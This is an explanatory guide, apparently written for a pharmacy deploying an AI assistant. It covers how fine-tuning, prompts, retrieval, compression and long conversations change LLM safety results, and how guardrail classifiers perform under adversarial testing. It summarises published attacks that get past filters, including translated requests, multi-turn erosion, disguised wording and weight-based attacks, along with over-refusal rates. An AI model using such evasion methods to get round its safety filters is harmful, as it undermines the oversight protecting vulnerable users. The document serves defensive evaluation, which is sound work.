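Changes that leave the weights alone, such as a new system prompt, can also make the developer's results misleading. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models with different system prompts and measured separately how readily each model refused requests of any kind and how well it distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. The prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused. Clearer prompts led to more refusals but did not reliably make the models better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

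The figures in *PsychoSafe* (2026) show the difference. A safety instruction raised one model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but also its refusals of safe requests that sound dangerous, from 13.2% to 24.0%. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. By this measure, the model's judgement improved only from about 1.34 to 1.50, while its general readiness to refuse shifted by about 0.49 on the same scale, three times as much. The instruction may still be worth having, since the pharmacy would rather refuse a harmless question than help with an overdose. But it has to measure both kinds of error to know what it is paying.

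Document search changes the input more drastically. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared eleven models with and without it and found that even a safe model with safe documents can give an unsafe answer. Indira Saravanan (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five open models under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the harmful answer, related documents without the answer, and random harmless documents. Models that refused well without documents didn't always refuse well with them, and some gave unsafe answers even when the documents were harmless. The pharmacy's leaflets often contain the harmful answer, because a leaflet has to state what happens in an overdose.

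The evidence on tools and more complicated wrappers is more reassuring. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored tests on six leading models. Letting a model alternate between reasoning and tool use, or having several copies of it work together, changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The score fell by 7.3 points when a wrapper split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and merged the answers. Much of that drop may be a measurement effect, because splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and changing the question format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points.

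The averages also hid large differences. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the splitting wrapper made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that a company has to test each configuration separately. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals, so the reassuring averages don't apply to an assistant that cancels orders or answers questions about overdoses.

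### Longer conversations and other languages

Customers rarely stop after one message. *TAF-MED* (2026) simulated users who said that they intended to treat themselves and then asked follow-up questions. Across 4,000 conversations, 26.4% of the first replies were unsafe, 63.0% of the second and 53.1% of the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations. Among conversations that began safely, 24.4% later turned unsafe with Grok 4.3 and 96.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These simulated users resemble the pharmacy's customers more than an attacker does, because someone treating their own back pain doesn't know that they are testing a safeguard.

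*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that, with a persistent simulated attacker, the share of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that a firm refusal at the start is weak protection, since models that refused outright ended up about as harmful as models that had partly complied from the beginning. However, its statistical analysis also found that conversations with safer first replies tended to be safer overall, so a single-message test still has some value.

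The risk from other languages has changed a lot since 2023. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that when Yong and colleagues translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data, the success rate against one widely used model rose from under 1% to 79%. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) ran a similar test on 13 newer models in ten languages, and the gap between the best- and worst-supported languages was within one percentage point for all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

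That is reassuring for a company that uses one of those models, but less so for the pharmacy, whose model is much smaller and has had further training, probably on transcripts in one language. Translated test questions may also miss the way people actually describe a danger. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that requests in languages with little training data connect only weakly to the safety patterns a model learned in English, and it calls for tests that go beyond translation. Spanish has plenty of training data, so the risk is lower for the pharmacy, but it should still ask Spanish-speaking staff to write the questions.

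### Updates that nobody announces

The model a company rents may change without the company doing anything. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers that offer their models over the internet and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. Anthropic came closest because it names the fixed version it tested, but customers still have to trust that the same version and safeguards are running.

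Hosts also introduce differences. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Only one of the seven hosts in the study, Together AI, disclosed how far it compresses each model. Another, Replicate, labels each model with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that nothing has changed. The pharmacy can calculate the same kind of code for files it downloads, so silent updates are a concern only for components that someone else runs, such as a hosted classifier.

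For those components, it can repeat a fixed set of requests and compare the results. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic:

drift = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different outcome

The outcomes are broad types, such as answering, refusing or passing the customer to a person. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outcomes differ. To judge whether this points to an update, the pharmacy has to run the same version twice, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. If 28 outcomes differ between those two runs, 30 is not evidence of an update. Comparing outcome types also misses cases where the system still answers but now gives the wrong dose, so someone has to check the content separately. *RADE* recommends adding new questions each time, because an update can behave well on familiar ones.

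Without a null test, which repeats the same tests on an unchanged model, testers can easily mistake random variation for an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the code it wrote the next day failed one. The researchers suspected a silent change to the model, but normal variation between its answers could produce the same result.

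### Compressed weights

Companies often compress a model to run it on cheaper machines. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits. The pharmacy's model, which has 8 billion weights, takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes every weight slightly, even though it uses no new training data.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision can greatly change how often it refuses requests, even when the average across models barely changes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), small models refused an average of 18.6% of safe requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But at 4 bits, one Qwen model's refusals of safe requests rose by 22.4 percentage points, and a slightly larger Qwen model's fell by 15.2. At 8 bits, no model changed by more than 3.6 points,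 and none of the changes was statistically significant. Earlier research reviewed in *Silent Alarm* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests can also rise or fall. The models with the largest changes had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the pharmacy's model may change less. Storing its weights at 8 bits would be the cautious choice if the machines have enough memory.

### What the pharmacy has to test again

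The pharmacy can't add up the published effects of its changes, because they vary from model to model and nobody has measured its particular combination. The result that matters is the one for the finished assistant. If that result is bad, the pharmacy can find the cause by putting the same questions to the original model, the fine-tuned model and the finished assistant, with the same settings and the same judge. A loss that first appears in the fine-tuned model comes from the transcripts, and one that appears only in the finished assistant comes from the wrapper or the compression.

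Some of the developer's results still hold after nearly all of these changes. If the original model couldn't help someone make a pathogen, fine-tuning it on 20,000 conversations about painkillers and parcels won't have taught it to do so.

| Change | Developer's results that still count | What to run again | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Low scores for dangerous skills that the new data don't teach | Refusals of dangerous medicine questions, acceptance of harmless ones, quality of answers | Refusals can collapse while quality barely falls, and some models refuse too much instead |
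| New instructions | Capability tests | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, side by side | Instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses, not how well it judges |
| Document search | Low capability scores, if the documents don't supply the missing knowledge | The same dangerous questions with the real leaflets attached | A safe model with safe documents can still give an unsafe answer |
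| Tools | Refusal tests, for conversations in which the model uses no tool | Every action the assistant can take, through the finished software | Average effects are small, but single models moved by more than 16 points in either direction |
| Longer conversations | Single-message tests, for the first reply only | Whole conversations, including customers who treat themselves | Unsafe replies rose from 26.4% to 63.0% after one follow-up |
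| Another language | Results in the languages that the developer tested | Questions written by people who speak the customers' language | The gap has nearly closed in the leading models but may remain in small or fine-tuned ones |
| Silent update | None for the new version; old results serve as a baseline | A fixed set of questions and a fresh one, after a null test | The same name can refer to a different model |
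| Compression | Most results at 8 bits, as a first estimate | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests at the precision in use | Averages hardly move at 4 bits, but one small model's unnecessary refusals rose by 22.4 points |

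## How guardrail classifiers work and how they perform under adversarial testing

Fine-tuning may have made the pharmacy's model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the pharmacy now relies more on the guardrail classifier. The vendor advertises a detection rate for the classifier, but in published tests such rates have often held for familiar kinds of requests and fallen sharply for unfamiliar ones.

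Most current guardrail classifiers are fairly small language models that their makers have fine-tuned to label text instead of answering it. When a customer writes to the assistant, the pharmacy's software first sends the message to the classifier, together with a written policy that describes what counts as harmful. Like any language model, the classifier calculates how probable each possible next word is, but only two words matter here, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The software can turn their probabilities into a score:

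score = P(unsafe) ÷ (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" has 0.3, the score is about 0.67. The software blocks the message if the threshold is 0.5, but passes it to the model if the threshold is 0.8. The software then checks the model's answer in the same way, usually with the question attached, because nobody can judge an answer like "up to eight a day" without knowing what the customer asked.

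*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants. The filter outputs a single word, allow or block. About 93% of the text it processes is the same policy and instructions every time, so the servers can reuse most of the computation, and a check typically takes 19 to 25 milliseconds. Uber's filter rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit. The pharmacy should find out how its own filter handles long texts, since an answer with several leaflets attached could exceed the limit. A filter that read only the first part would miss anything harmful in the rest.

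### Detection and false positives

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured both effects on a classifier he had built at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI systems. The last column uses his false-positive rates to estimate how many of the pharmacy's 999,000 harmless requests a month would be blocked.

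| Threshold | Openly harmful requests detected | Attempts to break a model's safeguards detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless requests the pharmacy would block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 69.7% | 71.2% | 6.8% | about 68,000 |
| 0.9 | 64.7% | 59.5% | 3.7% | about 37,000 |

Raising the threshold would prevent the pharmacy from wrongly blocking about 31,000 requests a month. It would also let about 50 more of the 1,000 harmful requests reach the model, if they resembled the openly harmful ones in the test. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a block. If the threshold stays where it is and blocked customers get only a refusal, many of them can't find out when to take their tablets. If a pharmacist answers them instead, the pharmacy pays for those 31,000 extra replies.

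Some products offer no such adjustment. Fomin also tried instructing a general model to judge each prompt. Depending on the instructions, it detected 11% to 93% of the malicious commands hidden in documents and flagged 0.5% to 18.9% of harmless prompts. One specialised filter in his tests detected 99.8% of openly harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

The same thing can happen in a product that customers are already using. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the filter of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. For one new kind of attack, the filter detected 97.4% of the harmful messages, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless messages written in the same form. After Sangfor retrained it, the filter detected 97.7% of the harmful messages and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. Retraining took the filter from nearly useless to good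 on these messages, but the detection rate hardly changed.

Vendors and researchers often combine the two kinds of error in one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × harmful items flagged ÷ (2 × harmful items flagged + harmless items flagged + harmful items missed)

A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1, or 100 when the score is a percentage. F1 depends on the share of test items that are harmful, so it is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform in a product where harmful requests are rare. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an F1 of about 0.94 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. With the same two rates in the pharmacy's traffic, it would flag 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Its F1 would be about 0.15, and 11 out of every 12 requests it blocked would be harmless.

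### When the vendor's list of harms differs from the buyer's

A classifier can only be expected to catch what its maker counted as harmful. Meta, for example, publishes two filters with different purposes, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard detected 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 15.2% of attempts to get a password out of a model. Prompt Guard 2 detected 36.7% of the harmful requests and all of the password attempts. A buyer who doesn't check what each filter is meant to detect could easily pick the wrong one.

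Many guardrail classifiers cover medicine poorly. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on prompts whose danger is clear only to someone who knows the technical terms of medicine, finance or law. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Classifier | Medical prompts | Average of six public tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.0 | 36.7 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 21.7 | 48.1 |
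| Llama Guard 3 | 69.1 | 78.9 |
| WildGuard | 81.0 | 84.2 |
| ExpGuard | 91.2 | 85.7 |

OpenAI's service scored 79.0 on a public test set that OpenAI had made itself, so it can classify some content reasonably well. But it checks for other kinds of content, so a pharmacy that relied on it to stop dangerous questions about medicines would have almost no protection.

ExpGuard's lead is probably smaller in practice. The researchers had a language model write the harmful test prompts from Wikipedia terms, and they trained ExpGuard on prompts made the same way. Team members with banking experience checked the financial labels, but no doctor or pharmacist checked the medical ones. Without the specialised prompts in its training data, ExpGuard's overall score for the three fields fell from 93.3 to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's 84.4. These limitations do less to explain the general filters'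 result.

A vendor's list of harms can also be too broad. ExpGuard's list includes controlled substances and unqualified professional advice. That suits most companies, but a pharmacy sells some controlled substances and wants its assistant to explain how to take them, so it has to write its own list, with examples of what to block and allow on each topic, and ask the vendor to match it. This is easier with a classifier that takes its policy from the user, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, though the pharmacy then has to test its own policy.

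Some gaps reflect national politics. Ming and colleagues added misinformation about territorial sovereignty to Sangfor's list of categories after finding it in customers' traffic. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classifier had an F1 score of 21 on this category, compared with 68 to 96 on six public tests. Llama Guard 3 scored below 1 on the same category, though many buyers outside China wouldn't consider either low score a fault.

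*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested classifiers against written safety policies from several fields and found that they held up better under attack for the most severe harms than for milder ones. They also tended to miss harmful content more often than they raised false alarms. Advice to take two medicines that shouldn't be taken together may seem mild compared with instructions for a weapon, so a pharmacy shouldn't assume that a vendor's results for weapons also apply to medication advice.

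### Young's test with public and new prompts

Vendors usually report results on public test sets. A classifier can do well on these because its training data contained the same or very similar prompts, a problem called benchmark overfitting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten downloadable classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

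Accuracy here is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a classifier labelled correctly. Comparing accuracy on the public and new prompts is misleading because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A filter that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points with no change in its quality.

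The detection rates below, calculated from Young's published percentages, allow a fairer comparison. They are ranges because the percentages don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each classifier got right.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful public prompts detected | Harmful new prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged, both sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
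| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |

Qwen3Guard's drop reflects worse detection, since it caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, because it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

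The pharmacy should compare classifiers by their detection rates on new prompts and their false positives, not by how much detection drops between public and new prompts. Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where a company expects new attacks. That would be bad advice for the pharmacy because this classifier, though its results are stable, detects only half of the harmful prompts and flags a third of the harmless ones. The newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had a larger drop because it did far better on the public prompts, but it did about as well on the new ones, given a margin of error of 8.2 points.

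It's also unclear how much of Qwen3Guard's drop comes from overfitting. The new prompts, which Young wrote for the study, are also harder to classify because their harmful purpose is less obvious than in most public ones. Some of the published examples of the new prompts ask how an organisation protects itself, which many buyers would want an assistant to answer. Others try to persuade a shop to give an undeserved refund, which few safety policies cover. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that the classifiers had seen the public prompts in training.

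The paper also contains numerical errors. The prompts in its list of sources add up to 1,545, not the stated 1,445, and the harmless ones add up to 610, not 510. The text gives Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B a miss rate of 12.5%, but the results imply about 50%. The comparison of public and new prompts covers nine classifiers, although the paper draws its conclusion about all ten. The main accuracy figures are consistent with a test of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, so the errors probably don't affect the result for Qwen3Guard. Still, a buyer shouldn't reject a product based on this study alone.

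Young found another failure that a detection rate doesn't show. Two classifiers sometimes replied to the prompt instead of labelling it, and some of these replies contained the harmful material the prompt had asked for. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, according to an automatic count that Young checked only on a sample. A well-built system never shows the classifier's output to the customer, but the software may find no label in that output and let the request through.

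The wording of a classifier's instructions can also affect its accuracy. When Young gave the classifiers seven differently worded sets of instructions, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1 point, but the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. The pharmacy should use the instructions from the vendor's own test, or test the classifier again with the instructions it plans to use.

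### The Joint Research Centre's test of 15 models

Young's new prompts differed from the public ones in several ways at once. A test at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, is easier to interpret because it used the same requests before and after altering them. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guardrail classifiers and a general model with two sets of instructions, for 15 setups in total. They began with 100 openly harmful requests and 100 safe ones. Eleven of the 15 setups missed at most 8 of the harmful requests, and none flagged more than 3 of the safe ones.

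The researchers then disguised the requests in various ways and tested the classifiers again. Llama Guard 3 8B, which at the time accounted for 56% of guardrail model downloads from Hugging Face, had missed 1 harmful request out of 100 before the disguises. Minor changes raised that to between 20 and 32, depending on the kind of change, and some heavier disguises got every request past it. The lightest version of one attack succeeded against the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average, and a heavier version succeeded at least 81% of the time against each of them. The researchers computed that attack from the classifiers' weights, so it is a greater danger to a classifier that anyone can download than to one that stays on the vendor's computers.

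IBM's Granite models seemed to resist many of the disguises, but they also often flagged safe requests disguised in the same ways. They were probably reacting to the unusual form of the text. Even ordinary spelling mistakes in safe requests raised one small Granite model's false-positive rate from 3% to between 40% and 62%. That would be a serious problem for a pharmacy, whose customers may misspell the names of their medicines.

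The test uses only 100 harmful requests, all in English and all obvious, so it is better at finding weaknesses than at showing that a classifier is safe. Bassani and Sanchez warn against reading the good results as evidence of general robustness. They also point out that the model may still not answer a request that gets past the classifier. They tested no commercial moderation services, and neither did Young, who cites terms of service that restrict adversarial testing. Choi and colleagues included two, but there is much less public evidence about commercial services than about downloadable classifiers.

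A classifier's verdict can also change without an attack. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often verdicts change when classifiers read retrieved documents along with the text they judge. On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of requests and 8.4% of answers, and most changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. One model was among the most stable on requests but the least stable on answers. The pharmacy's assistant attaches leaflets to almost every medical question, so a vendor's results for messages without documents may overstate how well the classifier will perform in both places where the pharmacy uses it.

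### Fomin's test with whole datasets held out

Fomin's study addresses overfitting more directly. He used a simple classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt, and he tested it in two ways:

1. He collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, and merged two that were nearly identical. Six of the resulting 17 contained only attacks, five only harmless prompts, and six a mixture.
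2. For the usual test, he shuffled all the prompts together and divided them into five parts. He trained the classifier on four parts and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Prompts from the same dataset could therefore appear in both training and testing.
3. For the stricter test, he removed one whole dataset, trained the classifier on the other 16 and tested it on the one he had removed. He repeated this for every dataset.
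4. He pooled the scores from all rounds of each test and calculated how well they ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

The last step measures AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier's AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. For classifiers built on three other language models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165 between the two tests.

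This is probably because each dataset has a recognisable style. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. If one dataset consists entirely of harmless office emails, a classifier can label them correctly by recognising the format, without learning anything about attacks. Fomin is cautious about this explanation because removing the features he had identified as shortcuts barely changed the result. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

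Pooling may exaggerate the drop somewhat, since the scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers and may not be on quite the same scale. But accuracy was also lower within individual datasets, by 1.2 to 25.4 points in the six that Fomin could compare. He works for a company that sells security products, but the result is more credible because it is unflattering to his own classifier.

The pharmacy can't repeat this test on a vendor's classifier because it would need the training data. The vendor can run it and should have the result ready. The next best test uses messages from the pharmacy's own customers, which the vendor has never seen.

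### Better results from newer and narrower classifiers

Most of the classifiers in these tests date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a new classifier with 4 billion parameters flagged 9.8% of the harmless items in its makers' test. An Alibaba classifier of the same size flagged more than twice as many while detecting harm about equally well. If the pharmacy's customers sent messages like the test items, the new classifier would still block nearly 98,000 harmless requests a month, which is far too many.

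Vendors can also repair a filter quickly once they know what it misses. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor found 15 kinds of threats that its live filter had let through or handled badly. An automated system retrained the filter for 14 of them, typically in 16 to 24 hours, whereas the company's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours for each. On the six that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, F1 scores rose from between 22 and 84 to between 96 and 99, and results on general tests stayed roughly the same. The test messages for these threats came from Sangfor's own traffic, so other vendors' filters did worse on them. The automated system failed twice on the 15th threat, an attack in a language with little training data. The process also covers only single exchanges, not longer conversations.

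Filtering is easier when an assistant has a narrow job. Uber's filter uses a list of what each assistant is for and blocks everything else. On Uber's own benchmark, this raised the detection of requests outside an assistant's job from 57.3% to 93.5%, while false positives stayed below 4%. A list of forbidden requests alone caught only 14.5% of them. The pharmacy could use the same approach to block requests for computer code or legal advice, but it would help less with the pharmacy's worst risk, because a question about a fatal dose is still a question about medicines.

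Pal and colleagues report that, in production, Uber's filter blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests and lets through requests it should block less than 2% of the time. These are the most encouraging figures available from a live product, but the paper gives no counts for them and doesn't specify whether the 2% is a share of the requests that should have been blocked or of all traffic. The difference matters for the pharmacy because only 0.1% of its requests are harmful, so a filter that let everything through would be wrong about just 0.1% of all traffic. Uber also accepted some risk to keep the filter fast and convenient. It chose a model that let through 15% of attacks in its selection test over a slower one that let through 7%.

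These figures come from companies or researchers testing their own products, mostly on fixed sets of messages. Attackers who adapt to a filter succeed more often than such tests suggest. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

### Questions for a guardrail vendor

The pharmacy should ask these questions in writing before it buys, and try to get the important answers into the contract.

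| Question | Answer that should count against the vendor |
| --- | --- |
| What are the detection and false-positive rates at the threshold we would use? | A detection rate alone, a single F1 or AUC score, or two rates measured at different thresholds |
| How does your list of harms match ours? | The number of categories, or a "medical" category that the vendor can't define |
| How well does the classifier do on datasets you left out of training entirely? | Results only for a random sample of the data it was trained on |
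| How well does it do on new prompts written by someone outside your company? | Results only for public test sets |
| How many test items were there for each harm and language? | One total for everything |
| Did you test it on both requests and answers, with documents attached and in long conversations? | Results only for single messages |
| What happens if a text is too long, the output contains no label or the service is down? | The text goes through, or the vendor doesn't know |
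| What got past the classifier in your last adversarial test, and who ran the test? | Nothing got past it, or there was no such test |
| How long did you take to fix the last serious failure, and what did you test again afterwards? | No example, or a test of the new fix alone |
| May we test it ourselves, including with attacks? | No |

A vendor can give a weak answer and still be acceptable. A small vendor may truthfully say it has no results for long conversations, and the pharmacy can run that test itself when it tests the whole assistant. A vendor that claims nothing has ever got past its classifier is more worrying, because it either hasn't tested very hard or is withholding results. Refusing to allow any testing should normally rule a vendor out. The pharmacy should keep all the replies, including the bad ones, because after an accident they will show what it knew about the classifier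 when it bought it.

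## Testing the assembled system before launch and after

A vendor's answers describe the classifier and a model card describes the original model, but customers will use the two together, along with the pharmacy's instructions and leaflets. The pharmacy has to test that combination itself. The work has seven steps:

1. List the harms that the assistant could plausibly cause.
2. Set a tolerable rate for each harm.
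3. Write fresh test cases.
4. Run them through the whole system, with the filter off and then on.
5. Have people check a sample of the automatic judgements.
6. Decide whether to launch.
7. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

The pharmacy should set the tolerable rates before it sees any results, because a team that has spent months on an assistant will find it easy to call almost any result tolerable.

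### Harms and tolerable rates

Pharmacists and support staff should write the list of harms, because they know what customers ask. The list has to cover more than the 1,000 harmful requests a month, because the assistant could also give a wrong dose in reply to an innocent question or block someone who urgently needs an answer. The figures in this table are invented, as are the pharmacy's other traffic and error rates below.

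| Harm | Requests a month | Tolerable rate | What that allows each month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving a fatal dose or a method of self-harm | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 answers, or one every five months |
| Helping someone get a prescription medicine without a prescription | 800 | 1% | 8 answers |
| Giving a wrong dose in reply to an ordinary question | 50,000 | 0.01% | 5 answers |
| Blocking a harmless request | 999,000 | 2% | about 20,000 blocked requests |

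No formula gives a tolerable failure rate, but the support staff's current rate is a useful comparison, since the assistant will replace people who also make mistakes. A pharmacist could estimate that rate by reading 500 old staff replies and counting the dangerous ones. The tolerable rate also depends on how severe the harm is, so the table allows a failure rate for prescriptions that is ten times the rate for fatal doses.

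Separate rates also keep a good average from hiding a bad result. Five harmful answers a month would be well within the limit if all five concerned prescriptions, but 25 times over the limit if all five gave someone a fatal dose.

### Writing and running the test cases

The test cases should be new, because the classifier's maker may have trained it on the public ones. For each harm, the staff write direct requests, misspelled ones, requests with a professional pretext, and whole conversations that approach the subject gradually. They also need a harmless counterpart for each harmful request. When Ming and colleagues retrain Sangfor's filter on a new category of harm, all the harmless examples are on the same topic as the harmful ones and differ only in what the person wants. The same method works for tests. For example, a frightened parent might ask, "How many of these tablets are dangerous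 for a toddler?"

The staff should save half the cases, unopened, for the final decision. If the programmer reads the failures and rewrites the assistant's instructions, running the same questions again mostly tests how well the new instructions fit those questions.

The tests have to run through the same software that customers will use, with the real leaflets, the compressed weights and the same length limits. The pharmacy runs every request on a private copy with the filter off, to see what the model answers, and again with the filter on. It records whether the model gave a harmful answer and whether the filter would have blocked the question or the answer. It needs both results for each request because separate error rates don't show how often the model and the filter fail together.

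Thousands of answers are too many for two pharmacists to read, so another language model usually judges them. People then have to check some of its verdicts, including those on answers it passed. Suppose the judge labels 40 of 3,000 answers harmful. The pharmacists read all 40 and agree that 30 are harmful. They also read 300 of the 2,960 answers that the judge passed and find that 3, or 1%, are harmful, which suggests about 30 harmful answers among all those it passed. The best estimate is therefore 60 harmful answers in total, twice as many as the pharmacists would have found by reading only the flagged answers.

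### How many harmful answers get through

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 5% of harmful requests. Suppose also that the filter misses 10%, counting its checks of the question and the answer together. If the two fail independently, the calculation is

harmful answers = requests × share the model answers × share the filter misses

which gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 a month. Now suppose that fine-tuning raises the model's figure to 20%, and that customers write requests of a kind the filter hasn't seen, so that it misses 66%. The result is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.66 = 132 a month. The model has become four times worse and the filter 6.6 times worse, so the number of harmful answers rises about 26-fold.

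These inputs are illustrative but plausible. A miss rate of 66% is about what Young's results imply for one popular classifier on new prompts.

Independence is probably a bad assumption. It means that the filter is just as likely to catch a harmful request that the model answers as one that the model refuses. The filter is usually a language model too, and its maker may have trained it on the same public collections of harmful requests that the model's developer used. A harmful request worded as a nurse's question could easily get past both. In the worst case, the filter misses every harmful request that the model answers.

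| Situation | Model answers | Filter misses | Harmful answers if failures are independent | Harmful answers if the same requests defeat both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, familiar requests | 5% | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned model, unfamiliar requests | 20% | 66% | 132 | 200 |

In the worst case, the filter adds no protection beyond the model's own refusals. The assumption matters most when both the model and the filter appear to work well. It could make the estimate ten times too low for the original model, but only about 1.5 times too low for the fine-tuned one.

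The pharmacy can avoid the assumption by replacing the filter's overall miss rate with its miss rate on the requests that the model answers. Suppose the filter misses 10% of all harmful requests but 40% of the 50 that the model answers. Then 20 harmful answers a month get through, instead of the 5 that the overall rate predicts. A rival filter that misses 20% of all harmful requests but only 14% of those 50 would let through 7. The pharmacy should buy the rival, although its advertised detection rate is lower (80% instead of 90%).

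Measuring the filter's miss rate on harmful requests that the model answers takes many test cases. If the model answers 50 of 1,000 harmful test requests, only those 50 provide evidence. If the filter misses 5 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 3% to 22%. The staff can narrow this interval by writing more requests of the kinds the model tends to answer.

### What a clean test result supports

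Suppose the pharmacy sends 3,000 independent requests about fatal doses and gets no harmful answer. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the probability of seeing no failure in n tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, that probability is about 5%, so the pharmacy can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. A quick approximation for other sample sizes is

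upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

This only just meets the tolerable rate for fatal doses in the table above. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, and two to 0.21%. For wrong doses, with a tolerable rate of 0.01%, the pharmacy would need 30,000 tests without a failure, and a pharmacist would have to check many of the answers. It would be better to redesign the software to display the leaflet's dosing passage word for word or send the question to a pharmacist.

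The word "independent" is important here as well. If a program makes 100 variants of each of 30 questions, the pharmacy has 3,000 requests but not 3,000 independent tests, because variants of one question tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of variants per question and r measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With r at 0.2, the 3,000 requests are worth about 144 independent tests. The upper limit is then roughly 2%, about 20 times the tolerable rate.

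A low rate per request also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

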